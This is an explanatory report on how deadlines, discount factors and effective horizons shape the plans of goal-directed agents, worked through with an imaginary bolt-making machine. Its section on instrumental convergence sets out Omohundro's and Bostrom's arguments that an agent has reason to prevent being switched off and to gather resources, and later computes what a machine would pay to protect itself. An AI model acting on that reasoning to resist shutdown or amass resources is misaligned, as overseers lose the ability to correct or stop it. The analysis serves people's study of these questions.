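# How time horizons and discounting shape the strategies of goal-directed agents in a finite universe

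## What the agent wants and how time enters its plans

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions for the sake of their outcomes, such as a person, a firm or a machine. Its horizon is the last moment it considers when choosing, and discounting means giving a later reward less weight than an earlier one. Economists use both ideas to study saving and investment, and computer scientists use them to design programs that learn from rewards. Horizons and discounting matter most for an agent with limited means, which has to divide what it holds between consuming it now, saving it, investing it and using it to get more.

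The running example is an imaginary machine with a store of energy. It values only steel bolts, which it makes using one unit of energy each. At each step it can make bolts, save its energy, spend energy on solar collectors that bring in more later, or take energy from somewhere else.

### Utility, policies and Markov decision processes

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that act. The gaps between the numbers matter as well as their order. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, while going without has utility 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine,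 which averages to 4, so she should take the umbrella. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked the same way, but going without would average 4.4 against 4, so she should leave the umbrella behind. Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant never changes which option she should choose, and this determines when discounting matters.

The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the usual argument for describing an agent with a utility function. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up time and energy without getting anywhere it prefers overall. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility leaves itself open to exploitation. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, doubts how far a related argument about inconsistent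 beliefs applies, because an agent that expects to meet no cunning bookmakers, or that simply refuses bets, loses little from some inconsistency and saves itself effort. A utility function is therefore an idealisation that real agents fit more or less closely. It is useful here because it lets us calculate the effect of a deadline.

A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may reach. "Build collectors, then make bolts" is a plan but not a policy, because it doesn't cover what the machine does if a storm wrecks the collectors. The standard setting for choosing a policy is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes in terms of states, actions, the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it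 got where it is. For the machine, the state is its energy, its collectors and its bolts. If it faces a deadline, the state must also include the number of steps left, since the best action with the same store of energy may be different with a hundred steps left than with one.

### Goals that score the end and goals that add up rewards

The machine's preference for bolts can take two forms. A final-state goal depends only on how many bolts exist at the end. A summed goal depends on the total reward the machine receives over all steps. People easily confuse the two because both amount to "make lots of bolts", but discounting affects them quite differently.

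Suppose the machine starts with 4 units of energy, invested energy grows by half at each step, and everything ends after step 3. The machine can make 4 bolts at step 1, invest once and make 6 at step 2, or invest twice and make 9 at step 3. The summed goal gives one unit of reward for each bolt as the machine makes it. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so the three plans score 4, 6γ and 9γ². The final-state goal gives its whole reward at step 3 under every plan, so the scores are 4γ², 6γ² and 9γ². The table shows the scores for a patient and an impatient machine, calculated for this report.

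| Plan | Bolts | Summed goal, γ = 0.9 | Summed goal, γ = 0.5 | Final-state goal, γ = 0.9 | Final-state goal, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make all at step 1 | 4 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.24 | 1.00 |
| Invest once, make all at step 2 | 6 | 5.40 | 3.00 | 4.86 | 1.50 |
| Invest twice, make all at step 3 | 9 | 7.29 | 2.25 | 7.29 | 2.25 |

With the summed goal, the patient machine invests twice and the impatient one makes its bolts at once. The choice switches at γ = 2/3, where growth of one half exactly offsets the discount. With the final-state goal, both machines invest twice, as would a machine with any γ above zero, because discounting shrinks every score by the same factor and so doesn't change which is highest. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) state the general result in *Time Consistent Discounting*, that rescaling all the discount weights by the same factor leaves the ranking of policies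 unchanged.

This result holds only if the date of assessment is fixed. In Murphy's overview, an agent earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal, with γ = 0.99. Arriving in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving in 17 is worth 0.84, so the agent hurries. Although the reward comes only at the end, the agent controls when the end comes. If the bolt machine could end its run as soon as its bolts were ready, its final-state scores would go back to 4, 6γ and 9γ², and its choice would again depend on γ.

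Impatience doesn't affect plans for a fixed-date goal, but a risk of destruction can, because that risk changes what the final state is likely to be. Murphy notes that one can read a discount factor γ as a chance of 1 − γ that the whole interaction ends at the next step. Suppose the machine survives from each step to the next with probability s, and that finished bolts outlast it. The expected number of bolts at the end is then 4, 6s or 9s², depending on the plan (worked out here). These are the summed-goal figures with s in place of γ, so a machine that cares only about the final count will stop investing if s falls below 2/3.

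The two kinds of goal can rank plans differently even without discounting. Suppose the summed goal adds one unit for every bolt in existence at each step. Making 4 bolts at once then scores 4 on each of three steps, for a total of 12. Waiting one step also scores 12, and waiting two scores 9 (calculated for this report). Waiting two steps, which the final-state goal ranks first, is now the worst of the three plans because bolts made early exist for more steps.

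*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), one of the main formal treatments of why agents gather resources, uses a final-state goal, under which the value of a whole history is the value of its final state. Most work on learning from rewards uses summed goals. A result proved for one kind of goal does not automatically hold for the other.

### Three kinds of time limit

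A goal that sums rewards over time needs a rule for where the sum stops or how later rewards lose weight, and Lattimore and Hutter compare the common ones. Under a fixed deadline, rewards count in full up to a certain step and not at all afterwards. Under a moving window, the agent at each step counts rewards up to a set number of steps ahead, so the end of the window moves forward with it. Under a discount factor, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. The weight never reaches zero but soon becomes negligible. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, estimates that an agent with γ = 0.95 looks about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

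One small problem shows how the deadline, the window and the discount factor differ. Suppose the machine can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows as it waits. It is worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second and 3/4 on the third, and it keeps rising without ever reaching 1. Lattimore and Hutter use this problem for the window and the discount factor, and Hutter uses a nearly identical one for the deadline.

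- A machine with a deadline at step 10 waits until step 10 and collects 10/11. Push the deadline back and it waits longer. Push it back to infinity and it waits forever and collects nothing.
- A machine with a two-step window compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next step, and waits. On the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. It also collects nothing, although at every moment it intends to collect on the very next step.
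- A machine with γ = 0.9 values the first four options at 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58 (worked out here from Lattimore and Hutter's formula). It waits two steps, collects 3/4 and is done.

The window machine's trouble is that it is not time consistent. A time-consistent agent keeps wanting to follow its earlier plan unless it learns something unexpected. Agents with fixed deadlines or constant discount factors are time consistent, but agents with moving windows are not. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes this to bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts its own later choices. Chess programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead nevertheless use moving windows, and Lattimore and Hutter suppose that this rarely causes problems because few games reward endless delay.

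The other two limits also have difficulties. A deadline must be known in advance, but Hutter observes that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does. Choosing a discount factor doesn't require naming a date, but it still sets a rough horizon, even if unintentionally. By Murphy's conversion, if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a life of about two seconds.

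An agent's horizon can also differ from its lifespan. A machine that will wear out in a year may still value bolts made a century from now, which gives it a reason to build a successor. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects agents to create copies or proxies for roughly this reason. Conversely, if a machine is built to last a century but has a horizon of one hour, its goal gives it no reason to keep running after the first hour.

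### Why different goals can lead to the same strategies

An instrumental strategy is something an agent does because it helps with a goal, not because the agent values it in itself. The machine, for example, builds collectors for the sake of bolts. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals share some instrumental ones. Bostrom argues that certain aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The two aims relevant here are survival and gaining resources.

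In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007, published 2008) argued that advanced AI systems would show "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His usual example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so being switched off is a very poor outcome by its own standard, and it has reason to prevent it. It also has reason to acquire resources, since more computing power improves its play and money buys chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013) adds that an agent will want resources early, because it can then use them for longer and can keep rivals from getting them first.

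Bostrom makes a more careful case for survival. If an agent's goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can promote that goal by surviving to act on it, which gives it a reason to survive. He argues that such agents also have reason to acquire resources, because mature technology can make matter and energy serve almost any goal. Once a probe can copy itself, reaching further resources takes so little effort that even a slight benefit justifies it. An agent that cares only about its home planet could still use distant matter to build defences for the planet or computers to plan its use. Bostrom adds that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot expand easily, or for one that arrives after its competitors have taken everything.

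The argument that machines would protect themselves doesn't rely on a survival instinct. Omohundro's chess robot protects itself because it would play less chess if it were switched off. The common objection that machines have no survival instinct because they did not evolve therefore misses the argument. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites the researchers LeCun and Zador for this objection. A better target is the role of time, which Omohundro and Bostrom both build into their premises. Omohundro's robot wants to win as many games as possible, with no deadline. If its goal were to win one game this afternoon, the same reasoning would give it grounds to protect itself only until evening. Bostrom's agent has a goal that extends "some way into the future", and a deadline or discount rate determines how far.

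Bostrom considers discounting, mostly in his notes. He grants that a very high discount rate could deter an agent from investing in new technology, but he denies that discounting must eventually stop its expansion. Discounting shrinks the present value of resources acquired in the far future towards zero, and it shrinks the present value of what the agent gives up then to acquire them by the same factor.

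A calculation made for this report supports Bostrom's conclusion in some cases but not others. If an agent gives up something worth c at step t and receives a benefit b after d further steps, the venture is worth γᵗ(γᵈb − c) to it today. Whether that value is positive depends on d but not on t, so a venture worth undertaking now is still worth undertaking in a million years if d stays the same. For an agent that can use new resources where it finds them, d stays about the same, and Bostrom's conclusion holds. For an agent that has to carry them home, d grows as it expands, and further expansion eventually stops being worthwhile unless the benefits grow fast enough to offset the discounting.

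### What "finite universe" means

In a "finite universe", as the phrase is used here, space need not have an edge, but the matter and energy an agent can ever reach are limited, and so is the time it has to use them. Bostrom gives one physical reason for these limits. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so remote regions become permanently unreachable and colonisation must eventually end.

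These limits simplify the problem. Murphy gives two purposes for a discount factor: keeping an endless sum of rewards finite and favouring early rewards. In a finite universe, the first purpose largely disappears. If every bolt takes a unit of energy, the machine can never make more bolts than there are units within reach, so the sum stays finite even with γ = 1. If its goal rewards each bolt at every step, the limit on time keeps the sum finite. Discounting then reflects what the agent wants or an estimate of the dangers it faces, and is no longer mathematically necessary. The limits also rule out endless growth, so "invest everything until the last moment" can no longer mean investing forever.

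Time limits can affect how much risk an agent takes as well as how fast it spends. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that act on a limited budget, and finds that short horizons can make them seek risk where long ones make them neutral or cautious. In one example, with the same budget and rewards, the agent picks a risky action when it has 100 rounds to play but not when it has 200. The final-state machine, by contrast, invested twice at every discount factor above zero. Which of an agent's strategies change when its time limit changes?

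## Discount functions and how far ahead they make an agent look

A constant discount factor is one way to weight rewards by when they arrive. More generally, an agent can give the reward at each step t its own weight wₜ, and the list of these weights is called a discount sequence. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) requires only that the weights be nonnegative and have a finite sum. The sequence determines how much of the future matters to the agent at each step, and so how far ahead it has reason to plan.

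### The effective horizon

The remaining weight at step t, written Wₜ, is the sum of wₜ and all later weights. The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps k for which Wₜ₊ₖ/Wₜ is at most a small fraction ε. With ε = 0.01, it is the number of steps, starting at t, needed to cover at least 99% of the remaining weight.

Geometric discounting uses a constant factor γ, so that wₜ = γᵗ. After k steps, the fraction γᵏ of the remaining weight is left. The effective horizon is therefore the logarithm of ε to base γ, rounded up. For ε = 0.01, this gives 459 steps at γ = 0.99 and 44 steps at γ = 0.9. This horizon does not depend on t, so the agent looks equally far ahead throughout its life.

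Authors use different thresholds for how much of the discount weight the horizon must contain. Hutter counts the steps that contain half the weight, which gives 69 steps at γ = 0.99. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) uses 1/(1 − γ), which gives 100 steps and leaves about 37% of the weight beyond them (calculated here). The figures 69, 100 and 459 (the count for 99% of the weight) all describe the same agent, so a claim that an agent "looks 100 steps ahead" means little without the threshold.

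*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses the effective horizon to replace an endless sum of rewards with a finite one. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, ignoring rewards past the horizon changes the total by at most a fraction ε of its maximum. The guarantee fails if later rewards can be much larger than early ones. At γ = 0.9, one bolt 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003, but 40,000 bolts at that distance outweigh one bolt now (this report's calculation). An agent whose investments grow quickly may therefore care about dates far beyond its effective horizon.

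The table gives the effective horizon for five kinds of discounting, calculated here with ε = 0.01. In the formulas, k is the step at which the agent judges a reward and t is the step at which the reward arrives.

| Discounting | Weight of a reward at step t | Horizon at step 1 | At step 50 | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 100 steps | 1 up to step 100, then 0 | 99 | 51 | 1 |
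| Moving window of 10 steps | 1 for the 10 steps from k, then 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | γᵗ | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Power (quadratic) | 1/(t(t + 1)) | 99 | 4,950 | 9,900 |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + t − k) | none | none | none |

Power discounting makes the horizon grow in proportion to the agent's age. With quadratic weights, Hutter's half-weight horizon equals the agent's age. He remarks that people aged k years seldom plan for much more than the next k years. He also likes that the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance.

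One of Hutter's examples shows how a constant horizon differs from a growing one. An agent receives a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for each of the next two, 1 for each of the next three, 0 for each of the next four, and so on. Its average reward approaches 1/2. If the agent uses quadratic weights, the value it assigns to its future also approaches 1/2, because its growing horizon always covers many of these runs. If it discounts geometrically, that value swings ever closer to 0 and 1, because the runs eventually become longer than its constant horizon.

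Hyperbolic weights have no effective horizon because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. A deadline makes the sum finite and so creates a horizon. If everything ends after 10,000 steps, the first 75 steps carry half the total weight, but it takes about 9,070 steps to cover 99% of it (calculated for this report). The weights fall steeply at first and then hardly at all, which is why a hyperbolic agent changes its mind.

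### Which agents keep to their plans

The weight an agent gives a reward can depend on how far away the reward is or on its calendar date. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gives the example of drinking champagne next 26 September. He may care more about the occasion as it gets closer, or care about it equally all along because it is his birthday. Only a weight that depends on distance changes as time passes, so only that kind can make him revise a plan without learning anything new.

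Strotz proved that if the weight an agent gives to future utility depends only on the delay, the agent keeps to its plans only if it discounts at a constant rate. With a constant rate, a division of spending between 1957 and 1958 that looked right in 1956 still looks right in 1957, because the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 hasn't changed.

Lattimore and Hutter extend this to agents whose weights may change with age in any way. They prove that an agent is time consistent in every environment exactly when, at each step k, its weights for the remaining steps are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those steps at the start. If this condition holds, the agent is consistent because multiplying all weights by a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. If it fails, the relative weight of two future steps has changed, so the agent now prefers one of two rewards at those steps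 that it once valued equally. Slightly adjusting one of those rewards then makes the agent's current preference the opposite of its earlier one.

Strotz's result is that a consistent agent whose weights depend only on delay must discount geometrically. The weight of step t + 1 judged at step 2 equals the weight of step t judged at step 1, because the delay is the same. For a consistent agent, it also equals a constant times the weight of step t + 1 judged at step 1, with the same constant for every t. Each weight is therefore a fixed multiple of the one before it.

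By the same theorem, a fixed lifetime is consistent because every step up to the deadline has weight 1 whenever the agent judges it, so the ratios between weights never change. A moving window is inconsistent because these ratios do change. With a two-step window, for example, step 3 has no weight at step 1 but has as much weight as step 2 once step 2 arrives.

Power discounting is time-consistent even though the agent's horizon grows. With quadratic weights, step 200 has about a quarter of the weight of step 100, whether the agent is at step 1 or step 100. The agent becomes more far-sighted as it ages, but its plans stay consistent because the relative weights of future steps don't change. An agent that used geometric discounting and raised γ as it aged would change those ratios, and Hutter notes that this breaks consistency.

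Small inconsistencies do little harm over short periods. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, judged by its original weights, cannot be much more than the total change in its weights over the steps that matter. Rounding errors and cutting off a geometric sequence at a large enough depth therefore cause little loss. But the changes add up, and they construct a case in which the agent loses nearly as much as this limit allows.

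### Reversals and reasons to bind a later self

Some experimental studies use hyperbolic discounting to explain why people change their minds. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow.

The same thing happens to an agent that gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + t). Suppose it can have 10 units at once or 15 units one step later. If the choice is immediate, the options are worth 10 and 15/2 = 7.5, so it takes the 10. If the choice is five steps ahead, they are worth 10/6 ≈ 1.67 and 15/7 ≈ 2.14, so it plans to wait for the 15. One step before the choice, both are worth 5, and when the choice arrives, it takes the 10. A geometric agent compares 10 with 15γ at every distance, so it never switches.

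Five steps ahead, the hyperbolic agent has reason to stop its later self from taking the 10. It would give up to 3.3 of the 15 units for a device that forced it to wait, because it values 11.7 units six steps away as much as 10 units five steps away (calculated here). Strotz calls this precommitment and opens his paper with Odysseus asking his crew to tie him to the mast. His everyday examples include savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to spread a nine-month salary over twelve months. He thinks people would bind themselves more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities, but uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open.

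An agent that can't bind itself can still take its later choices into account. Strotz calls this consistent planning, and it means choosing the best plan among those the agent will actually carry out. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1 the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, at step 2 it can take 3 and finish, or take 1 and receive 3 more at step 3. At step 1 it gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the options score as follows:

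- taking 4 at once scores 8;
- continuing and then taking 3 at step 2 scores 5;
- continuing to the end scores 9.

At step 2, however, the agent gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. Finishing at step 2 then scores 9 and continuing scores 6, so it finishes. An agent that trusts its plan expects 9 but gets 5, while one that foresees its later choice takes the 8. If the second agent could bind itself to the plan, it would get 9 instead.

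To find such plans in general, Lattimore and Hutter treat the agent at each step as a separate player in a game and look for a policy that no player would want to abandon alone. They prove that one always exists, though there may be several. The agent with a two-step window, which delays its reward forever if it assumes it will stick to its plans, has two such policies. It collects at odd steps under one and at even steps under the other, so either way it gets its reward by step 2.

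*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reviews the economist Laibson's model of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which approximates hyperbolic weights in discrete time. Agents in this model have inconsistent preferences over time, and they save less than agents that discount geometrically, even when they correctly predict their own later choices. The shape of the discount sequence, as well as its length, can therefore affect how much of a limited energy stock an agent saves.

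If a time-inconsistent agent could rewrite its own discount weights, the best change by its present standard would be to fix permanently the weight it now gives each calendar date. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem implies that the rewritten agent would be time consistent, so it would need to make this change only once (worked out here). Its policy would then have to depend on the date as well as on its circumstances. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) argues that earlier work on hyperbolic discounting in learning agents overlooked the need for time-dependent policies, and reports better performance from a time-consistent method.

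### Waiting forever, and tasks beyond the horizon

An agent can also fail when its weights are consistent. Hutter's example, which he summarizes as "immortal agents are lazy", is an undiscounted immortal agent that waits forever for a growing reward. Unlike the agent with a moving window, it never changes its mind, but it has no best plan because collecting the reward one step later always yields more. For any finite lifetime, the best policy is to wait until the last step. As the lifetime grows, that policy approaches never collecting, which yields nothing.

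With any discount factor γ below 1, the agent eventually stops waiting. In Lattimore and Hutter's version of the problem, it waits 2 steps at γ = 0.9, 30 steps at γ = 0.999 and 315 steps at γ = 0.99999 (calculated for this report). The wait grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

A lower discount factor creates the opposite problem. Hutter points out that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one. A horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. At γ = 0.9, an agent would refuse to give up one bolt now for 100 bolts 44 steps later, because it values the later bolts at 0.97 of a bolt now (our calculation). With a higher γ, the same problem appears at longer delays.

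The same difficulty affects learning. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines whose average payouts it doesn't know. For any γ below 1, the policy that is best by the agent's own weights can leave it playing a worse machine forever, because the gain from more testing would come too late to carry enough weight. Quadratic weights avoid this because the horizon keeps growing until further testing is worthwhile.

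### An experiment with three discount functions

*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested geometric, hyperbolic and power discounting in AIXIjs, a browser-based program for simulating learning agents. The agent had an exact model of its environment, so learning errors could not affect the result. At each step it could take 4 points and return to the start, or move along a path that gave no points until the sixth move, which gave 1,000. Over 200 steps, always following the path scored 33,000 points, while always taking the 4 points scored 792.

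The agent planned by sampling possible futures up to 10 steps ahead, or 7 steps for power discounting. The researchers counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier.

Geometric discounting produced no inconsistent actions at any γ from 0.1 to 1. The agent always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less, and always followed the path when γ was 0.6 or more. At γ = 0.5 it moved erratically between the two, which the researchers attributed to errors in the search.

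Hyperbolic discounting produced inconsistency at only one setting of the steepness parameter, κ = 1.8, where all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to take 4 points once more and then set off for the 1,000, but at the next step it made the same plan again.

With power discounting, the agent took no inconsistent actions and became more far-sighted as it aged. For about 100 steps it took only the small reward. It then began to collect the reward of 1,000, going back to the small reward for a while after each success. These periods grew shorter until it followed the path to the larger reward all the time. It earned 15,412 points.

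These results show both patterns in a working planner, but the parameter values are a poor guide to where the patterns begin. The researchers report far-sighted behaviour when κ was above 1.8, although in their formula a higher κ makes distant rewards count for less. Under the formula with κ = 1.8, setting off at once is worth about 100 and setting off one step later about 89, so the agent should not have delayed. With the power weights they used, the 1,000 points were already worth about 164 to the agent at step 1, compared with about 10 for six small rewards (both comparisons were calculated for this report). The approximate search or some detail of the program probably contributed to the delays.

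### Three reasons to discount

*Decoupling Time and Risk* lists three purposes for discounting: expressing a preference for earlier rewards, allowing for an unknown end date, and making learning more stable. These purposes can lead to the same discount factor but give the agent different reasons to act.

Pure time preference means caring less about rewards simply because they come later. It is part of the agent's utility function, and an agent that discounts geometrically has no reason to change it, because a more patient successor would make worse choices as judged by the agent's present weights.

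Risk of destruction lowers the expected value of later rewards without making the agent care less about them. A constant risk at each step gives geometric weights. If the risk varies in a known way, the weights are no longer geometric, but the agent is still time consistent. At step k, the chance of surviving to step t is the original chance of reaching t divided by the original chance of reaching k. The weights at step k are therefore a constant multiple of the original ones, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires for time consistency (worked out here).

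The third reason is a planning shortcut. An agent with little data plans with an inaccurate model of the world, and errors in the model can do more damage to long plans than to short ones. Lefebvre and Durand split the agent's loss into bias, which is what it would lose by planning over a short horizon even with a perfect model, and variance, which is what it loses because its model is wrong. A shorter horizon raises the bias but can lower the variance by more. When it does, the agent does better with a smaller γ, even by long-term standards.

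How much an agent loses by having a short horizon depends on the environment. If its actions don't affect which state comes next, it loses nothing by setting γ to zero. Lefebvre and Durand find that partial observability, where the agent sees only part of the state, can also strengthen the case for a short horizon. It reduces how much the agent's actions change what it will observe, and it tends to reduce the differences in value between situations, so the agent gains less by looking far ahead. Every environment with finitely many states and actions has a threshold below 1, the Blackwell discount factor, above which raising γ further doesn't change the best policy.

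An agent can weaken the case for a planning shortcut by gathering data, because the variance shrinks towards zero as its model improves. It can also lower its risk of destruction, and only that risk gives it a reason to protect itself. Suppose two machines each make one bolt per step. One has a pure time preference of γ = 0.9 and faces no danger. The other values all bolts equally but has a 10% chance of being destroyed before each new step. Both value their future at 10 bolts and make the same choices about saving.

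A shield that halves any danger would double the endangered machine's expected output to 20 bolts, so that machine would give up as many as 10 bolts for it. The impatient machine faces no danger and would give up nothing. A machine with both the time preference and the danger would give up as many as 1.6 bolts, because the shield raises the value of its future from 5.3 to 6.9 bolts (all figures calculated for this report). Impatience thus reduces an endangered agent's reason to protect itself but doesn't remove it.

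### When a constant discount factor is rational

Researchers often choose a constant discount factor because it makes the mathematics easier. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asks whether rationality requires one. He starts from seven axioms. Four are the standard conditions for representing preferences by expected utility: asymmetry, negative transitivity, independence and continuity. The other three concern plans:

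- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions: the agent is indifferent between two policies if they lead to identical behaviour from where it starts.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks its future policies in the same way just before and just after an action.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the value approaches that of never switching as n grows.

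Pitis proves that an agent satisfying these axioms values taking action a in state s, and following policy Π afterwards, as

U(s, a, Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)],

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and E is the expected value. The discount factor Γ can vary with the state and the action. A constant factor satisfies all seven axioms, but the axioms don't imply one.

This is consistent with Strotz, because he assumed that the weight of a reward depends only on its delay, while Pitis lets it depend on what happens along the way. For example, a machine with a 90% chance of surviving each step in a storm and a 99% chance in a shelter has this kind of discount factor. It has no reason to abandon its plans merely because time has passed.

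In Pitis's main example, a walker must follow a cliff forever along a low, middle or high path, and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Staying on the low path has utility 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. These preferences, together with the values Pitis gives to routes that change level, satisfy all seven axioms, but no constant discount factor can reproduce them. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the best routes give the high path a value of −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order.

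Γ can even be greater than 1 for some actions, as long as future rewards are still discounted in the long run. Earlier proofs ruled this out by requiring the agent to put a finite value on every sequence of actions, including one action repeated forever. Pitis replies that many such sequences are impossible, and that a chess player, for example, has no need to evaluate a game that repeats the opening move e4 forever.

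A constant discount factor requires assumptions beyond the expected-utility axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adds an axiom called temporal γ-indifference and shows that it generalises two axioms from other work on sequential decisions, memorylessness and additivity. Without discounting, it is equivalent to additivity. Whether an agent ought to have a constant discount factor therefore depends on whether its preferences meet these extra conditions.

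A constant discount factor can nevertheless reproduce the agent's best behaviour. For any preferences that satisfy the seven axioms and have a best policy, and for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis proves that exactly one reward function gives the same optimal policy with the same optimal values. It may still rank inferior policies wrongly, which matters if the agent never finds the best one. The result also means that an observer who sees only an agent's optimal choices can't infer its discount factor without knowing its rewards. An agent may look patient because its γ is high or because its rewards are large for the actions a patient agent would choose.

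## Spending a fixed stock of energy before a deadline

The effect of a discount factor is easiest to see when an agent lives off a fixed store and decides only how much to use at each step. Economists call this the cake-eating problem. *The Cake-Eating Problem* (Schmidheiny and Wälti, 2002) introduces it with a girl whose cake will keep for ten days. She would rather eat today than tomorrow, but she enjoys each extra mouthful in a day less than the last. She therefore eats some every day, but a little less than the day before.

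Suppose the bolt machine has 100 units of energy and ten steps in which to use them. So far, each extra bolt has been worth as much to it as the last. Now bolts have diminishing returns within each step, so making c bolts in one step gives a reward of ln c (the natural logarithm). The machine can make fractions of a bolt, and it maximises the discounted sum of these rewards.

### Working backwards from the last step

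Backward induction solves the last step first and uses that answer to solve the step before it.

1. With one step left and x units in store, the machine uses everything, because energy is worthless to it afterwards. Its reward is ln x.
2. With two steps left, it chooses c to maximise ln c + γ ln(x − c). One more unit now adds about 1/c and costs about γ/(x − c) at the next step. These are equal when c = x/(1 + γ). The best total is then (1 + γ) ln x plus a constant.
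3. With three steps left, it maximises ln c + γ(1 + γ) ln(x − c) plus a constant, which gives c = x/(1 + γ + γ²).
4. Each earlier step adds another power of γ to the denominator. With n steps left, the machine uses x/(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹), which equals x(1 − γ)/(1 − γⁿ) when γ is below 1.

The result is a complete policy, so if a leak drains half the store at step 4, the machine uses the same fraction of what remains as it would have without the leak. Schmidheiny and Wälti give the same formula for the first step. The table, calculated for this report, applies the formula to 100 units over ten steps.

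| | γ = 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used at step 1 | 10.0 | 15.4 | 50.0 |
| Used at step 2 | 10.0 | 13.8 | 25.0 |
| Used at step 5 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 3.1 |
| Used at step 10 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Left after step 5 | 50.0 | 37.1 | 3.0 |

The same plan follows from a rule about marginal utility, which is the utility that one more unit would add. Along the best plan, marginal utility today equals discounted marginal utility tomorrow:

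u′(cₜ) = γ u′(cₜ₊₁).

Economists call this the Euler equation. QuantEcon's *Optimal Savings I*, a lecture on the version with no deadline, derives it by moving a tiny amount of consumption from one step to the next. If the move changed the total, either it or its reverse would improve the plan, so the plan could not have been the best. With logarithmic utility, the rule becomes cₜ₊₁ = γcₜ. At γ = 0.9, one more unit adds about 0.065 utility at step 1 and 0.072 at step 2, which is also about 0.065 after discounting (0.9 × 0.072).

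QuantEcon also shows that an extra unit in the store is worth as much as an extra unit used now. Impatience lowers what an agent would give up for more energy, but not to zero. At the start, an extra unit is worth 0.1 to the machine with γ = 1, about 0.065 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.5. It is worth 0.01 (calculated for this report) even to a machine with γ = 0, which burns all 100 units immediately.

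### How the shape of utility affects timing

If every bolt is worth the same, the machine does best to make all 100 bolts at step 1 whenever γ is below 1, even if γ is 0.999. At γ = 1, every schedule scores 100, so the machine is indifferent between them. *A Deterministic and Linear Model of Dynamic Optimization* (Lahiri, 2025) allows the weights on different steps to rise as well as fall. One of its results implies that if the weights rise to a single peak and then fall, the agent keeps the whole stock until the peak and uses all of it there.

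When rewards are linear, an agent should use all its energy at the single best moment, but when returns diminish, it should spread the energy over time, because using more at one moment lowers the value of the next unit used then. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find this division in problems from economics, biology and machine learning.

The standard utility functions c¹⁻ᶿ/(1 − θ) include the cases between these, with θ measuring how quickly returns diminish. Utility is linear at θ = 0 and approaches the logarithmic case as θ approaches 1. Under the Euler equation, energy use changes by a factor of γ^(1/θ) at each step. For 100 units, ten steps and γ = 0.9, this gives the following amounts (calculated for this report).

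| θ | Used at step 1 | Used at step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 65.1 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 21.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 15.4 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 9.1 |

Slow spending is therefore poor evidence of patience, because a machine with γ = 0.9 and θ = 5 follows the same schedule as one with logarithmic utility and γ of about 0.98.

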